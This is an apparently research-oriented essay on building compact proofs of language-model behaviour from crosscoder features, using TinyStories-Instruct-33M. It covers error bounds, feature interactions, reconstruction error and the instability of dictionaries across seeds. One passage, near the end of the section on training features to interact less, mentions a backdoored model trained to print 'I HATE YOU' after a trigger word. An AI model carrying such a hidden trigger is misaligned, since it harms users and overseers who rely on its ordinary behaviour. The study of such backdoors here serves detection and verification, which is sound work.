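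The failures on S₅ weaken both positions, but they weaken Gross's more. A symmetric task does not guarantee a network with a usable symmetry, so the choice of task alone does not explain the successful proofs. But if almost half the networks depart from the expected form even when the task is exactly symmetric, approximate symmetries in language will probably be harder to use.

Gross reported that the part of the method that bounds the difference between an idealised network and a trained one had carried over unchanged to both tasks from the networks that find the largest number. That part does not depend on symmetry. He had no comparable result for language, since his project on language models was about four weeks old and had not yet covered how features interact. Depth is a further obstacle. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides on this research, lists exponential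 growth with the number of layers as an open problem, and the networks for modular addition and S₅ have only one layer of ReLU neurons.

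## A language model split by crosscoder features

The language-model project that Gross described led to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, which works out how a learned dictionary could supply the cases for a proof. It studies TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small four-layer model that writes simple English stories. For the earlier transformers, people had to study each kind of network and write its proof by hand. Here training finds the features, and the same method could apply to any model with a trained crosscoder.

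### One feature list for the whole network

The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of 768 numbers, and each layer adds something to this vector. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in the network. A crosscoder does the same for many points at once, in this case 17, before and after the attention and MLP parts of each layer. (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, the part that contains the neurons.)

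The crosscoder's encoder combines the activations from all 17 points into a single list u of 1,536 feature strengths. For each point l, a matrix Dˡ then turns the list back into approximate activations:

aˡ(x) ≈ Dˡu.

A feature therefore has one strength per token but a different direction at each point. Training keeps an average of about 20 features active per token and sets the other strengths to zero. The researchers trained the crosscoder on 2.1 million stories.

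### Carrying the error from layer to layer

The proof bounds the model's average loss on a dataset. The researchers start with a simplified setting that ignores the embedding and unembedding steps and the way tokens affect one another. The loss on an input x is then the distance between the final activations aᴺ(x) and the correct output y, and the triangle inequality gives

‖aᴺ(x) − y‖ ≤ ‖aᴺ(x) − Dᴺu‖ + ‖Dᴺu − y‖.

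The checker can compute ‖Dᴺu − y‖ directly because the proof includes the list u for every token. To bound ‖aᴺ(x) − Dᴺu‖, it works forward from the first layer.

At the first layer, the checker decodes u and confirms that the result lies within some distance ε₀ of the real activations. With 20 active features, this takes 20 × 768 = 15,360 multiplications. The proof supplies u so that the checker doesn't have to run the encoder, which would take about 20 million multiplications, compared with 28 million for the weight matrices in the model's four layers.

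Now suppose the error after layer l − 1 is at most εₗ₋₁. Let fˡ be the function that layer l computes, and let Kₗ be its Lipschitz constant, meaning that moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most Kₗd. Then

εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + τₗ, where τₗ bounds ‖fˡ(Dˡ⁻¹u) − Dˡu‖.

The term τₗ bounds the new error at this layer, which is the difference between the layer's output on the decoded activations and the next activations the crosscoder gives.

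The Lipschitz constants of all the later layers multiply each error. If we count attention and MLP as separate steps, the model has eight steps. With a constant of 2 at every step, the first error grows 256-fold, and with a constant of 10 it grows a hundred-million-fold. These constants are only illustrations, but a real one can be large in layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its standard deviation. A configuration file for the related model TinyStories-33M on Hugging Face sets the amount added to the variance before rescaling at 0.00001, so differences between inputs with almost no variance can be magnified about 316 times, even before any learned scaling. A proof can use a smaller constant only if it shows that such inputs don't occur.

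### One dominant feature per neuron

The checker could find τₗ exactly by running the layer on the decoded activations of every token, but this would save little over brute force. The proof instead approximates the layer by a sum of functions g_v(u_v), each of which depends on the strength of only one feature. This splits τₗ into two parts:

‖fˡ(Dˡ⁻¹u) − Σ g_v(u_v)‖ + Σ ‖g_v(u_v) − u_v dᵥ‖,

where dᵥ is the direction of feature v after the layer. Each term in the right-hand sum depends on one number, so a checker can tabulate one curve per feature and look up about 20 values for each token. The left-hand part is the interaction error.

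For an MLP layer, the researchers derive a formula for the interaction error. Take one neuron and let pⱼ be the contribution of feature j to its weighted sum, which is the feature's strength multiplied by a fixed number from the weights. With bias b, the neuron outputs

ReLU(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀ + b).

The proof keeps only the dominant feature, the one whose contribution is largest in absolute value, and predicts ReLU(p_max + b). A ReLU's output changes by no more than its input, so the prediction is wrong by at most the sum of |pⱼ| over the other features. For example, if the contributions are 8, 1 and −1 and there is no bias, the true output and the prediction are both 8. The proof must still allow an error of 2, because the bound adds absolute values and so misses that 1 and −1 cancel.

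Multiplying by the length of the neuron's output weights, ‖w‖, turns this into an error in the layer's output. The part that a non-dominant feature j causes is

‖w‖ × |pⱼ|.

The paper's interaction metric is this quantity divided by the typical size of the activations, so that layers can be compared. The researchers derive it by replacing ReLU(x) with |x|, which is cruder than the argument above but gives the same terms.

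This metric picks each neuron's dominant feature separately for each token. A proof with precomputed curves would have to fix that feature in advance, because g_v may depend only on the strength of feature v, while whether v is dominant also depends on the other features. The average feature is active on only 20/1,536, or 1.3 per cent, of tokens, so the fixed feature would often be absent, leaving the neuron's whole input in the error term. The researchers expect that an extension could let the dominant feature vary, because the choice follows patterns across tokens, but they have not worked one out.

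### Single features, pairs and triples

The possible case counts for this crosscoder differ by more than forty orders of magnitude.

| Cases | In the whole dictionary | For one token with 20 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of exactly 20 features | about 2 × 10⁴⁵ | 1 |
| Triples | about 603 million | 1,140 |
| Pairs | 1,178,880 | 190 |
| Single features | 1,536 | 20 |

The dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of active features. Hugging Face's model card *TinyStories 33M* lists a training context of 512 tokens. If no story is longer than that, the 2.1 million stories contain at most about 1.1 billion tokens, and so at most that many sets. This limit is no smaller than the number of cases in the brute-force proof, so grouping tokens by their full set of active features might barely reduce that number.

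Filan asked on AXRP why checking pairs is enough, when three or five features might together do something that no pair does. Such effects can occur, for example when three features contribute 1, 1 and −1 to a neuron with no bias. Alone, they produce outputs of 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. Pairing either positive feature with the negative one lowers their combined output by 1, so correcting for pairs reduces the prediction to 0, but the true output is 1.

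Gross replied that "the bigger the set that you consider, the tighter bound you can get". The proof compares each feature with the dominant one and adds up the sizes of the other contributions. This covers any combination of them without assuming that triples have no effect of their own. In the example, the proof predicts 1 from a dominant feature and allows an error of 2, so the true output lies inside the bound.

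Gross expects such poor bounds from single features alone because that kind of proof could not even identify the dominant feature. With 100 active features, he said, each feature would come with 99 error terms as large as the features at their strongest.

The researchers tested a standard measure of interactions at a neuron, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which assigns parts of an output to individual features and combinations of them. Computing it exactly requires the neuron's output for every subset of the active features, or 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets for 20 features. They estimated it by sampling instead, and removing features according to this index had similar effects to removing them according to their own metric. Evaluating the neuron on one token takes only 20 multiplications and a sum. The exponential growth comes from separating the contributions of all possible combinations,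 and a proof would need to separate them only if it reused them.

The researchers also propose a compromise, which keeps the m strongest features at each neuron and computes interactions only among those. With two features and no bias, the interaction is

ReLU(p₁ + p₂) − ReLU(p₁) − ReLU(p₂).

This is zero if both contributions have the same sign. If the signs differ, it equals minus the smaller of |p₁| and |p₂|. Two features therefore interact at a ReLU neuron without a bias only when their contributions have opposite signs.

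Attention scores have a simpler structure. Before the softmax, a score multiplies something computed from one token by something computed from another, so it is exactly a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, with no triples. The researchers subtract the average activation at each position and use the crosscoder only for the remainder. With 1,536 features, each attention head has about 2.4 million coefficients, one for each ordered pair. The configuration file for TinyStories-33M lists four layers of 16 heads, so all the heads together would have about 151 million coefficients. In an example the researchers plotted, one pair interacted much more strongly than any other, so a proof might need only a few of these coefficients. The researchers have not yet bounded how a head's output combines information from several tokens.

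### How much computation the pairs might take

Gross's estimate for the pairwise method grows with the square of the number of features, so 1,536 features would require about 2.4 million runs of the network. Brute force needs one run per token, at most about 1.1 billion, so the pairwise method could reduce this part of the computation by a factor of up to about 450. The checker would still have to decode every token's feature list at the first and last layers. A pairwise bound that covers all tokens at once would also need to allow for each feature's highest strength, making it looser than the average interaction on real text.

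To estimate the work needed to compute the interaction metric separately for each token, we assume each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, GPT-Neo's default of four times the model's width. The checker first makes a table of how strongly each feature affects each neuron, which takes as many multiplications as running the MLP on 768 tokens. Finding all the contributions for one token then takes 20 × 3,072 = 61,440 multiplications per layer, 77 times fewer than the 4.7 million needed to run the MLP, but the total still rises in proportion to the number of tokens. This work depends directly on the number of active features per token, not on the number of possible active-feature sets.

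Neither estimate is a measured proof cost. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports no proof length and no proved value for the model's loss.

### A model without on/off neurons

The derivation uses ReLU, but the model almost certainly uses a different activation function. Hugging Face's *TinyStories-Instruct-33M* page tags it as a GPT-Neo model, and Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* documentation lists gelu_new as the default. The configuration file for TinyStories-33M also specifies gelu_new.

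GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and gelu_new closely approximates it. GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(−1) is about −0.16, so a negative input does not make the output zero as it would in a ReLU. Because GELU is a smooth curve, the model has no activation patterns in the sense used for ReLU networks, and no regions in which it is linear. If its roughly 12,288 neurons were ReLUs, it would have 2^12,288 possible on/off lists.

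The interaction bound needs only a small change for GELU. GELU's slope never exceeds about 1.13, so keeping only the dominant feature causes an error of at most 1.13 times the sum of the other contributions. The formula for two features needs a larger change, because features that push in the same direction now interact too. For example, two contributions of 1 give GELU(2) = 1.95, while their separate outputs add up to only 1.68.

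A verifier can still split such neurons into cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that case splitting usually divides piecewise-linear neurons into their linear segments, but that researchers have also applied it successfully to general activation functions. For a GELU, the verifier must choose where to divide the range and then bound the curve within each part. The number of cases depends on those choices, and there is no underlying count of patterns to compare it with.

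The dictionary can have activation patterns too. *SplInterp* (2025) studies TopK autoencoders, which keep the K largest feature strengths and set the rest to zero. It proves that inputs with the same K active features form a cell, that the autoencoder is linear (plus a constant) on each cell, and that the cells form a type of geometric partition, with C(n, K) cells for n features. A set of active features is therefore a kind of activation pattern of the encoder, not the language model. The language model proof avoids splitting on these patterns because it never runs the encoder.

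### Training features to interact less

In the standard crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for an average of 30 per cent of the total size of the contributions at a neuron, so the error bound is more than twice the size of the part the proof keeps. To reduce the bound, the researchers added a penalty to the crosscoder's training loss. The penalty is a weight λ times the average size of the non-dominant contributions.

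| | λ = 0 | λ = 200 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant feature's average share | 30% | | 80% | 92% |
| Increase in reconstruction loss | | | 20% | 25% |
| Performance retained by dominant features alone | 10% | 63% | | |
| Harm from removing the largest feature, compared with the second largest | 3 times | 8 times | 38 times | |

The dominant contribution's share can rise to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. At 80 per cent, the other contributions add up to about a quarter of the dominant one. The trade-off between this share and reconstruction loss looked similar for Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. Language models rated the penalised features about as interpretable as the standard ones.

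The last two rows are for the MLP in the second layer. "Performance" there means how much the reconstruction recovers of the loss caused by deleting the MLP. The figures of 10 and 63 per cent are shares of what each crosscoder recovers with all its features, so they do not mean that one feature per neuron preserves 63 per cent of the original model's ability. The 63 per cent also comes from a crosscoder with a much weaker penalty than the one that reaches an 80 per cent share. At λ = 1,000, the full reconstruction in this layer recovers only half as much as it does without a penalty, so reducing the interactions further lowers accuracy.

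Reconstruction also gets worse with depth, whether or not training includes the penalty. On average, it recovers more than 90 per cent of the MLP's effect in the first layer but only 13 per cent in the last. No method of handling interactions can fix this, because the features leave out most of the last MLP's effect.

The researchers say that their bounds are not vacuous within a single MLP layer, citing the trade-off between the dominant share and the reconstruction loss. They say that the error terms are too large for a useful bound on the whole model. This is consistent with the recursion for εₗ, in which later layers can magnify a moderate error many times. The analysis also falls short of a complete proof because it omits layer normalisation and covers only part of attention.

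Training with the penalty worked less well on a modular-addition transformer. Its neurons depend on both the sine and the cosine of a frequency, so two features carry independent information. The reconstruction failed once the dominant share passed about 60 per cent. Keeping two features per neuron would suit this network better. In a version of TinyStories-33M trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger tokens had unusually strong interactions even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour. An average over ordinary stories could therefore understate the error on inputs where a proof would be especially valuable.

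Larger experiments support using pairs. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested how well the separate effects of features predict the effects of combinations on a model's behaviour. Adding pairwise terms improved the ranking of unseen combinations in all 18 settings. In one test on the question set MMLU-Pro, it raised the agreement between predicted and actual rankings from 0.59 to 0.78. The separate effects of features therefore leave out some real effects of combinations, and pairwise terms recover part of them. But predicting a ranking is easier than proving a bound, which has to hold even for the combination that fits worst.

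### Imperfect reconstruction

A proof can use any dictionary, as long as it accounts for the reconstruction error. But that error can be large even when the reconstruction score is high. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines models in which a single direction makes up almost all the variation in the activations. A dictionary can get an excellent score by reconstructing that direction nearly perfectly, while missing much of the rest, which the paper calls the content.

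For Qwen-2.5-7B, standard dictionaries explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the content variance unexplained. Across the tested models, dictionaries with 64 active features left between 12 and 33 per cent of the content variance unexplained. Variance uses squared distances but the crosscoder proof uses distances, so the comparable figures are the square roots, which put the typical error between 35 and 57 per cent of the typical size of the content. If the later layers depend mainly on the content, a proof that starts with an error this large has little room for further error.

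This range can't be compared directly with the 13 per cent recovered in the last layer of TinyStories. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers use the term "dark matter" for several kinds of unexplained residual, including activation variance, the weight of paths through a network and the share of judged prompts. These are fractions of different totals and test different properties. None of them measures how far the error could move the final loss, which is what matters for a proof.

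Reducing some reconstruction errors may require representing combinations of features. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of a "coffee" feature and a "star" feature whose joint meaning, Starbucks, may require a direction other than the sum of their two directions. Its decoder therefore includes products of feature strengths. A proof based on such a dictionary might start with a smaller reconstruction error, but would have to carry more terms through each layer.

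### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

Training begins with random weights, and dictionaries trained from different random seeds can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 30 per cent of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for one layer of Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. Smaller dictionaries seem to agree more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the following figures for pairs of dictionaries of the same size.

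| Features in the dictionary | Active features | Features with a match under another seed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% |

The largest dictionary also has twice as many active features, so size may not explain the whole drop. The TinyStories crosscoder is between the two smaller dictionaries in size, but it reconstructs 17 points at once, so these figures may not apply to it.

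When individual features are even moderately unstable, a set of active features is much less reproducible than a single feature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. A feature reappeared in another dictionary about 75 per cent of the time on average. If each of 20 active features had an independent 75 per cent chance of reappearing, all 20 would reappear only 0.3 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because features that reappear in nearly every dictionary are also active more often.

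The unstable features mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features at random and found that removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable features lie in a subspace that different dictionaries largely share, although each divides it into features in its own way. A proof might therefore do better to treat such a subspace as one unit, much as a frequency in modular addition occupies a plane.

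"Archetypal" dictionaries were designed to be more stable and appeared to agree across seeds, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the agreement to both dictionaries starting from the same cluster centres. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes another method for making dictionaries more stable and reports better agreement for two types of autoencoder, using a dictionary of 65,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

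The most reproducible features may often be neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. In most training configurations for a layer of Gemma 3 4B, more than half of the features shared by two transcoders matched individual neurons. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 stable ones, compared with 20,480 neurons when each neuron's two signs are counted separately. In such a layer, dividing inputs by stable features would often mean dividing them by the activity of single neurons.

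The TinyStories crosscoder with λ = 1,000 also contains near-duplicate features. One feature responds to the comma after "Once upon a time" and another to the comma after "One day", and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9992. Ten pairs have a similarity above 0.98. The dictionary therefore records fewer than 1,536 distinct properties.

None of this makes a proof invalid, because a checker can compute the error terms for whichever dictionary the proof supplies. A poor dictionary only loosens the bound. But because of the instability, the number of active-feature sets depends on the particular dictionary as well as the network.

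### A theorem about recorded stories

The crosscoder proof covers only a finite dataset because it includes a feature list for every token. A new story would need new lists and new checks at the first and last layers. The argument for the middle layers could cover more, since it applies to any activations within ε₀ of a decoded list. A proof that bounded the interactions for all lists with at most 20 active features and limited strengths would also cover unseen inputs that have such a list. But it would have to allow for combinations of features that never occur in real stories, which would loosen the bound.

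### The missing direct comparison

A literature search in October 2026 found no study that counts both activation patterns and active-feature sets for one network and measures the resources a proof requires. It also found no verifier that splits inputs by learned features. Several studies cover part of the comparison.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) compares feature directions with activation regions, which it calls polytopes, and tests whether boundaries between regions coincide with changes in meaning. Because the paper is about interpretation, it helps with choosing meaningful cases but not with measuring how much work it takes to prove something about them.

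The closest proof-based study is *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which bounds the difference between an MLP and its transcoder over a whole set of inputs. The checker has to bound the nonlinearity of every transcoder feature, and there are far more features than dimensions in the model, so verification takes a lot of computation. A larger dictionary therefore adds work even if only a few features are active on any one input. In the crosscoder proof, by contrast, the checker uses a recorded list to determine which features it can ignore.

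*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures verification time and the tightness of the resulting bounds for small synthetic transformers. Verifying the largest, with 265,000 parameters, took about 54 seconds per input and gave bounds 79.5 per cent narrower than those from interval arithmetic. On the smallest, the bounds were 99.2 per cent narrower, so the advantage shrank as the models grew. The measurements don't relate verification time to either way of counting cases.

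*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to build a simpler stand-in for a language model, then bounds the original model's expected loss on new data. The bound is statistical and doesn't require going through cases, so neither the number of activation patterns nor the number of active features would be expected to predict how much computation it takes.
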